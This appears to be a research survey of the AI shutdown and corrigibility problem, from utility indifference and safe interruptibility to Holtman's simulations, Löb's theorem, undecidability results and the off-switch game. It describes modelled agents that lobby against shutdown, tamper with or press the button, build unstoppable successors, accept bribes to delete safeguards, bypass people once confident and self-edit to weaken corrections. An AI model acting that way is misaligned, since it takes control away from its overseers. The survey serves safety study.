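E[U_N | no press; a₁] = E[U_S | press; a₁] + f(a₁).

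Rearranging gives

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁].

The first part compensates the agent for the work it would have done, and the second subtracts whatever it expects to gain by shutting down.

With a shutdown payoff of 5, the correction after the default action is 10 − 5 = 5, so the agent gets 10 whether or not anyone presses the button. After either manipulative action the correction is 9 − 5 = 4, so the agent gets 9 in both cases. It therefore takes the default action, and neither the probability of a press nor the payoff c affects the choice any longer. This is Theorem 4, which states that the agent prefers whichever first action has the higher expected task utility given that nobody presses the button.

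The agent still shuts down when told to. By the time it sees a press, it has already taken its first action, so f is a fixed number and cannot affect its choice of a second action. The agent therefore picks whatever U_S ranks highest (Theorem 3). It chooses its first action exactly as a pure task maximiser would if it were certain that nobody would press the button (Theorem 5). Acting this way keeps it from manipulating people in the example above, but also produces two failures.

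### Unstoppable machines and a tiny arm

The first failure concerns successors. Suppose the agent writes software for heavy machinery on a building site. Its task is worth 10 if the software ignores shutdown commands, but 9.99 if the software obeys them, because that version takes slightly longer to write. If somebody presses the button and the software ignores it, the result is a disaster worth −1,000,000 under U_S, whereas a proper shutdown is worth 0.

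With the unstoppable software, the correction term is 10 − (−1,000,000) = 1,000,010, so after a press the agent gets −1,000,000 + 1,000,010 = 10. With the stoppable software it gets 9.99 whether or not the button is pressed, so it writes the unstoppable kind. Theorem 6 generalizes this result to show that the agent will not give up any task utility, however little, to avoid any loss in shutdown utility, however large. The correction term cancels the agent's losses from shutting down as well as its gains. Arbital concludes "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function", and adds that a self-modifying agent would treat its own shutdown code the way it treats the machines.

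For the second failure, suppose that a coin toss decides how well the task goes. Heads is worth 10 and tails is worth nothing. The agent can just watch the coin, or it can build a tiny arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. If it watches, an unpressed button reveals nothing about the coin, and the expected utility is

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.

If the agent builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. The expected task utility given no press is then 10, and the correction term gives the agent 10 after a press too. The agent therefore builds the arm, which violates requirement 3, even though the coin still lands tails half the time. Theorem 4 does not prevent this, because the arm raises the expected task utility given no press.

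An arm and a coin are harmless, but an agent that cannot reach its button could commit itself to doing damage whenever it gets bad news, so that people shut it down in just those cases. Conversely, if the programmers tend to press the button after an event that is very good news under U_N, the agent has a reason to change the programmers so that they don't, which violates requirement 2.

### What "otherwise" and "shut down" should mean

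Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about the button might fix the coin failure. They were less hopeful about successors, because two of their requirements conflict there. A pure task maximiser would also choose the unstoppable software, to avoid losing the hundredth of a point. An agent that meets requirement 5 exactly must therefore break requirement 4 whenever making its successors stoppable would lower its score at all.

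Someone has to decide how much task performance the agent should give up to keep its successors stoppable. There has to be a limit, since the agent might otherwise use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. Another version of Armstrong's method avoids the successor failure, but the group found that it makes agents act on false beliefs and take bad gambles.

The model also takes U_S as given, and that function is hard to write. A program on one computer that has barely affected the outside world can save its state and turn off the power. An agent halfway through putting up a building has no such obvious way to stop. If it drops control of its machinery at once, it may endanger people nearby. If it takes down everything it has started, parts of it must keep running for hours or days after the order. A rule that lets it stay active to dispose of dangerous materials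 could be interpreted in ways nobody intended. The paper concluded that the shutdown problem was still open.

### Putting the button beyond the agent's influence

One possible repair is to hold the odds of a press constant in the agent's calculation. Arbital describes an agent that always gives the no-press case a weight of 0.75 and the press case 0.25, whatever the true probabilities are. This agent has no reason to change the chance of a press, but it makes the coin mistake again. It can buy a lottery ticket, commit itself to pressing the button if the ticket loses, and then act as if the ticket had a 75 per cent chance of winning.

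Jessica Taylor's proposal from 2016, causal indifference, does better. It asks what would happen if someone set the button by hand, which is what "do" means in Carey and Everitt's definition of obedience. The agent maximises

E[U_N | do(no press)] + E[U_S | do(press)].

A button set by hand carries no information about a coin, so the agent gains nothing from the arm. On the building site, the unstoppable software scores 10 − 1,000,000 and the stoppable software scores 9.99 + 0, so the agent chooses the stoppable software despite losing 0.01 points. Carey and Everitt confirm that this fixes the successor failure, provided that obedience is possible.

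They also built a case in which both kinds of indifference fail. Manipulating the user raises the agent's ordinary reward, and a manipulated user sometimes fails to ask for a shutdown that would be in the user's interest. Both agents manipulate the user and then obey the user's requests. The user's expected value is −1/4, compared with 0 if the system were off. An agent indifferent to the button has no reason to keep people informed about when to press it. Arbital raises a different worry, that an agent reasoning this way ignores real correlations. If people press the button because they smell smoke, for example, the agent cannot treat the press as evidence of a fire.

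### Learners that do not learn from interruptions

The agents described so far know from the start how the world works. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong studied an agent that learns by trial and error while people keep interrupting it. Their example is a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so a trip outdoors earns 0.5 on average. The robot therefore learns to stay indoors, although nobody intended the interruptions to affect what it learned.

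Whether a program learns this lesson depends on one term in its learning rule. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step it moves that estimate towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward just received, γ is a discount on later rewards, and the maximum runs over all actions available in the next state, s′. Sarsa, a close relative, uses the value of the action it actually takes next instead of the maximum. Suppose the next state offers an action worth 10, but an interruption forces the agent into one worth 0. Q-learning still counts the state as worth 10. Sarsa counts 0, and after many interruptions it learns to avoid places where people interrupt it.

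Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, despite past interruptions, its own choices tend towards those that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. They proved that Q-learning has this property and that Sarsa lacks it. In their counterexample, one route is worth 2 if people never interrupt it, and another, which they cannot interrupt, is worth 1.8. When the chance of interruption is at least 50%, the first route is worth less than 1.75, and Sarsa settles on the second. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible with a small change, which is to update it using an action drawn from its own policy instead of the one the interruption forced. They also proved that an idealised agent, which no real computer could run, can be safely interruptible while learning to act well in any deterministic environment that a computer could simulate.

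The proofs require the agent to keep exploring, and constant interruptions could prevent this, so the button has to fail sometimes. Under one schedule in the paper, a press at step t takes effect with probability 1 − 1/log t, so after a million steps about 7 per cent of presses would still do nothing. A faster schedule, which counts visits to each state separately, lowers the failure rate to 0.1 per cent after a million visits to a state. The paper leaves open whether the rate could fall even faster.

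They also did not know whether policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly instead of estimating values, could easily have the property. Developers now use such methods to train language models. Another open problem was how to handle scheduled interruptions, such as a shutdown at two every morning, which the agent should prepare for. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) examined groups of learners, where interruptions can change the joint policy that a central server learns for all of them.

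Some news reports treated the 2016 paper as a general solution to the off-switch problem. Arbital objects that Q-learning is easy to interrupt because its learning rule overlooks interruptions and assumes that the agent will always take the best action next. A more general agent could work out, before anyone had interrupted it, that a shutdown means less reward. The agents in the paper also cannot rewrite themselves or build successors, so requirement 4 does not apply to them.

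### Holtman's car factory

Koen Holtman, a systems researcher in Eindhoven, claimed a fuller solution in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019). Holtman simulated an agent that runs a car factory for 25 steps. At each step it can build ten petrol cars, worth 2 points each, or ten electric cars, worth 1 each. After the sixth step people press a button, and from then on the agent loses 2 points for each new petrol car. The agent can also build nine petrol cars and use its remaining resources to lobby for an earlier or later press. It gains about ten points by delaying the press a full step and loses only two with each lobbying action. An uncorrected agent with enough influence lobbies so effectively that people never press the button.

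The simulation reproduces Theorems 1 and 2. When Holtman raised the value of an electric car after the press to 1.5, the agent still lobbied for delay. At 2 it did not lobby, and at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier press. A correction term removed the lobbying at every level of influence tested. Like the 2015 term, it adds the value the agent would have gotten from the task and subtracts the value it can get after the press. But it calculates the value of the lost task from the actual state of the world at the moment of the press. In the coin example, the lost task would be worth 0 after tails, so building the arm would be worth 5, the same as watching.

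Holtman also changed how the model treats self-modification. Soares and colleagues had placed the utility function outside the world, where nothing could alter it. Holtman placed it inside, so the agent or anyone else might change it. The agent judges any such change by its present function. If it damaged its own shutdown goal, its altered self would shut down badly, but the correction term would still subtract the full value of a good shutdown, leaving a net loss. Holtman proved that this gives the agent a reason to protect the shutdown goal as long as the button has some chance of being pressed.

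The correction term alone does not ensure that the agent's sub-agents can be stopped. If a petrol assembly line that can stop costs the same as one that cannot, the agent is indifferent between them. It also will not give up one car's worth of production to keep the electric-car machinery from breaking down before it is needed. Holtman therefore added a sixth requirement, that the agent maintain whatever it needs for a minimally successful shutdown, and a 10,000-point penalty for any state in which it could no longer manage one. The agent then chose the stoppable line and maintained the machinery.

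The penalty works only for harms that the shutdown goal measures. A sub-agent that makes only petrol engines would escape it, because the goal counts finished cars. Holtman expects capable agents to prefer sub-agents they can stop anyway, since they cannot be sure which sub-goals they will need later. This is plausible but has not been proven. Even with a complete list of sub-agents, some cases would remain unclear. For example, the agent might have subsidised a hobby club whose members enjoy building petrol engines. After the button is pressed, the agent should presumably end the subsidy, but it is unclear whether it may disband the club or stop the members from founding another with their own money.

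Holtman concluded that the agent meets all five of the 2015 requirements and the sixth, under stated conditions. The table lists that result alongside the earlier ones.

| Requirement | Correction term of 2015 | Safely interruptible learners | Holtman's 2019 agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shuts down after a press | Yes | Yes, with a probability that rises towards 1 | Yes |
| 2. Does not prevent a press | Not if a press would follow good news | Does not learn to | Yes, if tampering costs resources |
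| 3. Does not cause a press | No: it builds the arm | Does not learn to | Yes, if pressing costs resources |
| 4. Builds only stoppable successors | No | Not modelled | Proved for its own goal, only expected for some sub-agents |
| 5. Otherwise does the task | Yes | Yes, in the long run | Yes, apart from the penalty |

The conditions on the second and third requirements are strict. The agent left the button alone when disabling it cut car production by one per cent, but disabled it when doing so raised production by one per cent. Holtman suggests making tampering harder. For example, the agent might keep its task goal only while it receives signed permission messages from a control centre, so it would have to break the encryption or attack the centre to escape a shutdown.

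The agent must also protect its goal from outside interference. In one simulation, a visitor offers it free petrol cars if it deletes its correction term. It refuses four cars but accepts six, and after deleting the term it lobbies like the uncorrected agent. With a penalty of 10,000 points for any change of goal, it refuses until the offer reaches about 5,000 cars. But an agent with a very large penalty might devote a lot of resources to defences against meteorites, or hand over cars to anyone who threatened to tamper with its goal.

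Even when everything works, the agent performs worse because of the safety measure, a loss known as a safety tax. It plans as if its current goal will last for ever. Given the chance just before the button is pressed, it stops production to build extra petrol-car machinery that it will never use. Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, calls this "bureaucratic blindness" and compares it to a government agency that keeps granting subsidies under a failing policy until the policy changes. The agency's staff may know the change is coming, but the decision belongs to their superiors.

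The 2020 design replaces the stop button with an input terminal, through which people can give the agent a new goal as often as they like. This eases the problem of defining "shut down", because people can write the details of a safe stop when they need one rather than before starting the agent. Holtman proved that the agent always acts as if its current goal were permanent, and that it is indifferent to who or what controls the terminal's future signals. The second proof covers only the signals, so the agent might still take the physical terminal apart for spare parts.

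A further simulation showed that this indifference does not always stop the agent from lobbying. Holtman changed the car-factory world so that if people order electric cars and petrol cars keep coming for three steps, they conclude that the system is faulty and wreck the petrol machinery. The real agent would obey the order, so this never happens. But the agent calculates its compensation by imagining a future in which it ignores the order, and in that future people wreck the machinery. This makes the compensation too small, so the agent gains by delaying the order. It lobbied when one lobbying action could delay the order by between 0.4 and 0.8 of a step, but not when its influence was weaker or stronger.

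In a note added to the 2019 paper, Holtman acknowledged that an agent can provably satisfy all six requirements and still lobby. The five requirements were only a minimum, and Soares and colleagues had said they were not yet sure what corrigible behaviour involves. Holtman was more cautious about sub-agents in 2020 than in 2019, and described the mathematics of proving them safe as "still largely open". Models with many agents in one world quickly become complicated, and in some competitive situations an agent can win by building a sub-agent that nobody can stop.

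## From 2013: whether one system can prove a more capable one safe

Holtman could not prove that every sub-agent would stop on command, even though the most intelligent thing Holtman's agents built was an assembly line. Ensuring that successors obey shutdown is harder when they are more capable than the system that built them. A chess player can't predict every move of a stronger opponent, since anyone who could would be just as strong. But the weaker player can still be confident that the opponent will win, based only on general knowledge of how good the opponent is. An agent that builds a more capable successor needs the same kind of confidence that the successor will keep its goals and safeguards.

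Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied whether a system could use mathematical proof to be confident that a more capable one is safe. Their "tiling" agents approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, so the pattern repeats the way tiles cover a floor. Löb's theorem, published in 1955, is an obstacle to the most straightforward version of such an agent.

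### Why an agent that relies on proof cannot trust its equal

Suppose the coffee robot takes an action only after proving the action safe, meaning that its off switch will still work afterwards. Its proofs use a formal system T, a fixed set of axioms and rules for reasoning about numbers and programs. The robot considers building a replacement that finds proofs much faster but uses T and follows the same rule. To approve the replacement, the robot has to complete this argument within T:

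1. The replacement takes an action only if it has found a proof in T that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, then the action is safe.
3. Therefore, every action the replacement takes is safe.

The robot can establish line 1 by reading the replacement's code. T cannot prove line 2 in general, even though the robot relies on T for everything it does.

The obstacle is Löb's theorem. For any statement P, if T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true", then T can prove P itself. So T can prove that its proofs of P are reliable only when it can prove P anyway.

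The proof uses a sentence about its own provability. Let L be the sentence "if T proves L, then P", and suppose T can prove that if it proves P, then P is true. The following argument can then be carried out inside T. If T proves L, then T also proves that it proves L, because it can check the proof. L and the fact that T proves L together imply P, so T proves P, and by our supposition P is true. This shows that if T proves L, then P, which is L itself, so T has proved L. T can check that proof too, so it proves P.

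If P is a falsehood such as 0 = 1, the result is Gödel's theorem that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

The robot could therefore accept line 2 for every action open to the replacement only if it could already prove every one of those actions safe, in which case the replacement's choice would not matter. The robot cannot prove the replacement safe, even if it is. The same difficulty arises if the "replacement" is the robot itself tomorrow, still running the same code. Limited memory doesn't remove the problem, because a version of Löb's theorem also holds for reasoners with bounded resources. LessWrong's reference page *Tiling Agents* calls the inability to form this kind of trust the Löbian obstacle.

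### Weaker successors, probabilities and logical induction

One way round the obstacle is to give each successor a weaker proof system. Adding to T the assumption that whatever T proves is true gives a stronger system, T₁. An agent that uses T₁ can complete the robot's argument for a successor that uses T. An agent that uses T₂, built from T₁ in the same way, can do so for a successor that uses T₁, and so on. An agent that starts with T₁₀₀ can approve a successor with T₉₉, but after a hundred generations the line reaches T and has to stop. Each generation can also prove less than its maker, which is a drawback because successors are supposed to be more capable, although they could still be faster and better informed. An agent also can't adopt the assumption that its own system, including that assumption, is sound, because by Löb's theorem it could then prove any statement, including false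 ones.

Another way is to replace proof with probability. Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. But probabilistic reasoning has its own problem with self-reference. Consider the sentence "this agent gives this sentence a probability below one half". If the agent knows its own probabilities exactly and gives the sentence less than one half, it knows that the sentence is true and should give it 1. If it gives one half or more, it knows that the sentence is false and should give it 0. Paul Christiano and colleagues avoided this contradiction in 2013 with an agent that knows its own probabilities to any desired precision, but never exactly. It can give the sentence a probability of one half and remain unsure whether its probability is below one half. No practical computer could run this agent.

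Armstrong's remark removed an obstacle but did not show that any agent would trust its successors. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some results of that kind. In the paper, an agent trusts a later version of itself if it does not prefer to modify that version. The agents maximise expected utility and follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action an agent would have wanted to commit to in advance.

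Their simplest theorem covers an agent that chooses its entire plan at once. If results depend only on the agent's outward behaviour, it gains nothing by rewriting itself, because it could have planned the same behaviour without the rewrite. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because an agent that decides only once never has to trust a later decision.

A more realistic agent decides one situation at a time, but may fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks the agent twice to press a red or a green button and erases its memory of the first choice in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, it does best to press red now. Such an agent would gain by rewriting itself, so the theorem has to assume that such situations never occur.

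In a further version, the agent knows only that its later self will follow the same decision rule, not what it will do. This is close to what a successor theorem needs. But the proof assumes that each modification changes only one of the agent's responses. It also assumes that the agent can estimate the value of its later choice as well as if it knew the choice, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

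These theorems show only that the agent does not strictly prefer to rewrite itself, so an indifferent agent might still do so. They also apply whether the agent's goals are good or bad. For control, it may matter more whether the AI trusts people. Demski and colleagues suggest treating corrigibility as that kind of trust, in which the AI is content to let people act as they choose.

Their proofs still assume an agent that can reason about its own reasoning without using any time or computing power. Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is a theory of belief for reasoners that have not had time to work everything out. Before anyone computes the billionth digit of pi, for example, it is sensible to give each possible digit a probability of one tenth, even though the answer is already fixed. The usual test of rational belief is that no bookmaker can offer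 you bets that are certain to lose you money. A reasoner with limited time will fail that test against a bookmaker who has calculated further, so logical induction requires only that no bettor with limited computing power can make unlimited profits from the reasoner's odds while risking a limited loss.

A reasoner that meets this condition handles many questions about its own beliefs well. However, its early beliefs can be almost anything, which is a problem for a decision rule that relies on what the agent would have wanted at the start. The rule also needs a probability for each belief state the agent might reach, and a full description of such a state is far longer than any sentence the reasoner has assigned a probability to so far. In 2023, Demski and Martín Soto added further conditions but did not produce a theorem about trust in successors. Demski and colleagues have conjectured which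 conditions would be enough, but they expect the resulting theorem to be "woefully unrealistic" even if the conjecture is right.

### A program that does harm only if a computation finishes

Human designers can reason outside the formal system they give an agent, so Löb's theorem does not stop them from trusting it. They are limited instead because no single procedure can tell all safe programs from all unsafe ones.

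This follows from the halting problem. In 1936 Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will finish or run for ever. If such a checker existed, someone could make it wrong by writing a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite, looping if the result is "finishes" and finishing if the result is "loops".

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, applies this to a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which of them may run. Programs must never open a certain safe. The argument has four steps:

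1. Take any computation C.
2. Write a program that runs C privately and opens the safe if C finishes.
3. This program breaks the rule if C finishes and obeys it if C runs for ever.
4. A gatekeeper that always judged such programs correctly would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

For example, the program could search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and open the safe if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture, which Pérez-Acle describes as an open problem, is that no such number exists. Tests of up to a million steps find nothing wrong with the program, but proving it safe would prove the conjecture.

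Alfonseca and colleagues made the argument about harm from superintelligent machines in 2021. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) describes their result as showing that no method can decide in general whether a sufficiently expressive system's action will cause harm. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) applies the reduction to corrigibility. The agent in its proof idles while another program runs, and the agent misbehaves only if that program halts. No procedure can decide for every program whether it halts, so none can decide for every agent whether it will ever violate corrigibility. Adding an oversight process that can answer some of these questions does not help if the agents under inspection can consult it too, because the process cannot decide in general whether programs that consult it will halt.

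Rice's theorem (1953) is more general still. It shows that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) applies the theorem to alignment and contrasts such properties with facts about a program's text. Anyone can check whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, but that reveals little about whether the machine is safe.

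Some violations are easier to prove than others. If a program must not open a safe, a record of it doing so proves a violation, but a thousand steps without one do not prove that the safe will stay shut. Pérez-Acle proves what finite evidence can establish about three kinds of rule.

| Rule for the program | Can finite evidence expose every violation? | Can finite evidence clear every compliant program? |
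|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report whichever secret it holds | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |
| Any of these, judged only on the first N steps | Yes | Yes, but it can take about N steps of computing |

The third row applies to shutdown. A rule that an agent must eventually shut down after every order has the same form as a rule that it must eventually answer every request. An agent that has not stopped yet may just be slow. A deadline makes violations provable, because an agent given one minute to stop has disobeyed if it is still running after that. But even with a deadline, no method can prove obedience for every agent that would obey every future order.

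Gumbau Mezquita extends the argument to systems that modify themselves. No algorithm can decide in general whether a safe system will still be safe after its next modification, because the next version's safety is also a property of its behaviour, so Rice's theorem applies. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that a safety certificate can last only if the system has stopped changing its behaviour.

### Time limits and machines that always halt

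Undecidability depends on programs being able to run for ever, so Nayebi proposes checking an agent only for a fixed number of steps. Nayebi states that if this number is not too large compared with the length of the agent's description, a randomised program can quickly decide whether the agent could violate corrigibility within those steps. The program can do this without revealing the developer's model weights or user logs to the verifier.

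If nothing is left to chance, the verifier can run the agent and watch. But the result looks too strong when chance is involved, because an agent counts as safe only if its probability of a violation is exactly zero. For example, an agent might draw 100 random bits and disable its switch only if they solve a certain logic puzzle. Test runs would almost certainly never find a solution, so the verifier would have to work out whether one exists. A verifier that was fast on all such agents would also solve all such puzzles fast, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

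Sampling can support a weaker claim. About 30,000 clean runs give 95 per cent confidence that the chance of a violation is below 1 in 10,000 per run, provided that the runs resemble real use. They give no information about steps after the runs end, when an agent could still misbehave. Nayebi considers horizons of thousands of tokens, the length of current adversarial tests, whereas long-term control has to last for years. Pérez-Acle also proves that a checker that is always correct must use essentially the whole time limit on some programs. In the worst case, checking that an agent will stay safe for a year takes about as much computing as running it for a year.

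A more radical proposal is to build only machines that are certain to halt. Gumbau Mezquita attributes this to Melo and colleagues (2025), who argue that developers can in principle check such a machine exhaustively if it also has a finite number of possible inputs. But a machine that reads just 300 bits has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible inputs, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Gumbau Mezquita mainly objects that the check covers only one machine. If the machine can turn itself into another, the guarantee must cover every finite machine it might become. Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no general procedure can confirm all the statements that hold in every finite structure.

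That reply assumes the machine may turn into anything. Suppose an agent works through a series of short tasks, each of which halts. What it stores after one task affects the next, so checking each task separately is not enough. Engineers often handle this by finding an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every step provably preserves. They can then prove something about an endless series without examining each step.

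### Programs built to be checked

Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that judges every program correctly, but designers do not need one. They can write each program together with a proof that it is safe, and discard any program they cannot prove safe. This discards some safe programs, but the ones they keep may be enough. In *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that nobody can fully control superintelligence, yet accepts that a fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe is completely verifiable. Yampolskiy also fairly complains that researchers work on the control problem without having shown that it is solvable, but the undecidability theorems do not show that it is unsolvable. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's observation that a claim of impossibility covers every design anyone could think of, so a single counterexample would refute it.

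Pérez-Acle's results fit this reply. A gatekeeper can work from a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse, without classifying the programs in between. In simulations on 2.2 million random programs, the obstruction was far from typical and came from programs built to defeat the checker. This is only partly reassuring, because a capable system trying to get past a gatekeeper would not write its programs at random.

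The same approach can work for a system that rewrites itself. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a small working example in which programs can change the interpreter that runs them, but only with a proof that every program that already worked will still give the same result. The proof checker Lean verifies each proof. One accepted change makes a number at the front of an expression mean multiplication, so (2 3 4) gives 24 while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. Lean rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because no valid proof exists.

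Amin's system keeps its guarantee as it changes, so Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion holds only for systems that may modify themselves in any way. Proof-carrying code does sacrifice that generality, as Gumbau Mezquita says, but it is unclear how much an agent would lose. Gumbau Mezquita also argues that an AI able to audit a general AI must itself be general and so needs its own auditor. This does not apply to a proof checker, which can be far simpler than whatever wrote the proof. Language models could propose changes and write the proofs, and people would have to trust only the checker.

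Löb's theorem becomes relevant again if the system can also change what the checker requires. Amin allows such changes only if another gate, one level up, approves them, which resembles the chain of ever stronger proof systems. The theory of such towers is one of the questions Amin leaves open. The property in the example also concerns only the results of programs inside a computer, so it is far easier to state than the safety of a plan for an electricity grid.

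The usual objection to building AI so that it can be checked is that developers do not build it this way. Nayebi considers restricting agents to a checkable class but dismisses the option because people are unlikely to accept the restriction. This is a prediction about people's behavior, which laws or a bad accident could change. At present, developers train large neural networks without knowing in advance what computation will result, and without a proof that it is safe.

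Großmann lists results showing how hard it can be to add a proof afterwards. Checking even simple properties of networks built from a common type of unit is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. For one idealised kind of transformer, the design behind language models, the memory needed can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Großmann notes that these are worst-case results, so a particular network may be much easier to check. The results make a general-purpose certifier for trained networks unlikely, but they do not rule out a certificate for one narrow property of one network.

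Someone would also have to decide what to certify. In separate work from 2025, Nayebi found that people and AI systems face inherent complexity barriers to agreeing on many objectives at once, even if they only need to agree approximately and both have unlimited computing power. Nayebi concludes that designers should settle on a small set of values, which motivates the ranked safety goals in the corrigibility paper.

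If a trained system keeps learning, a certificate for what it does today may not cover what it will learn. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) describes a learner that responds to both task rewards and human corrections and can edit its own learning rule. Suppose each edit helps with the task but halves the weight on corrections. After ten edits, a correction has less than a thousandth of its original effect. The learner has never refused an instruction, still performs well and may pass every behavioural test.

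Wang and colleagues suggest giving the learner a standard batch of corrections after a self-edit and measuring how far its behaviour shifts beyond the cases in the batch. This could catch the shrinking weight early. Unlike Amin's gate, the test samples the new learner's responses and proves nothing about them, so it could miss a learner that still responds to the standard corrections but has stopped responding to others.

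## From 2016: agents that are unsure what people want

The agents in the earlier shutdown-button models knew exactly what they were supposed to maximise, so they learned nothing about their goal when a person reached for the button. Stuart Russell and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, studied a machine that aims to satisfy a person's preferences but is unsure what they are. If the person tries to switch it off, that is evidence that it was about to do something the person would dislike. The machine may then have a reason to leave the switch alone, whereas Armstrong's method could at best make an agent indifferent to being switched off.

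### A reward that only the person knows

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues modelled this idea as a game. The older method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers someone's reward function from their behaviour, assuming that they pursue it well. It has two faults as a way of giving a robot its goals. First, a robot that watches someone get coffee every morning and adopts the reward function it infers will want coffee for itself. Second, someone who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher, because they never stop to show the robot where the spare supplies are.

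The game is a Markov decision process with two players, a person and a robot, who each act at every step. Both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state, a_H and a_R are their actions, and θ describes what the person wants. Only the person knows θ. The robot starts with a prior, which is a probability for each possible θ, and updates it by watching what the person does. Because they share a reward, the person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, although nobody programmed teaching or learning as a goal.

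In the paper's example, a person and a robot make office supplies. The person goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51. Someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. But a robot that started with no leaning either way and took the choice of two staples at face value would infer a strong preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, a robot that recognises this as a signal makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

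Acting as an expert would when alone is therefore not always the best way to teach. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (July 2026) proves that a robot which reads people's actions this way can also be limited in what it can infer, however rational the people are. If boiling water is the best first step towards both tea and coffee, watching someone boil water leaves the robot unsure which they want. The paper finds such a limit wherever every action that is best for one goal is also best for another.

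These games are hard to solve. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that the robot needs to track only the current state and its beliefs about θ, which makes the calculation much smaller. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the calculation by a further exponential factor and dropped the assumption that the person is perfectly rational.

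### Why waiting is never worse

The off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published later in 2016, reduces the problem to one decision. The robot is considering an action that is worth U to the person, but it doesn't know U. It can act without consulting the person, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

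Suppose the person knows U and always picks the better option. Waiting then yields U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative, which is max(U, 0). Whatever U turns out to be, this is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same must be true on average, so

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The left side is the expected value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the better alternative. Waiting is therefore never worse. It is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, because the person then blocks some bad actions the robot would have taken, or allows some good ones it would have given up.

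For example, let the action be worth 10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, the person allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8.

The proof works only if the person's choice is connected to U. If lightning struck the switch half the time, regardless of the action's value, waiting would be worth only 0.5 × 4 = 2, and the robot would do better to act at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that this is why a robot that treats the person as part of the environment is indifferent at best.

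### How confidence erodes deference

People make mistakes, so suppose the person chooses wrongly with probability e. They now block some good actions and allow some bad ones, and waiting is worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e.

Acting is still worth 4, so the robot bypasses the person once e exceeds one third. The robot can therefore defer to a fairly unreliable person, but this threshold falls quickly as the robot becomes more confident that its action is good.

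| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Error rate above which it bypasses the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 − 12e | 33% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 − 11e | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 − 10.01e | 0.2% |

A robot that is completely certain will wait only for a person who never makes mistakes. The calculation also assumes that the robot loses nothing by asking. At 99 per cent confidence, even a perfect person's judgement adds only 0.2, so a robot that loses more than that by interrupting someone will not ask.

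Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved a more general version for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Its gain from waiting, compared with its best alternative, is

σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, π′ is the slope of π, and C is the event that the person overrules what the robot would have done. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and the person's choices respond sharply to what the action is worth. The second is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random. As the robot learns, its uncertainty σ² shrinks and the second term dominates.

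Sometimes anyone would want a robot not to let a person switch it off. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery should not give the child an off switch. But the robot uses the same calculation to decide whether to let its own engineers switch it off.

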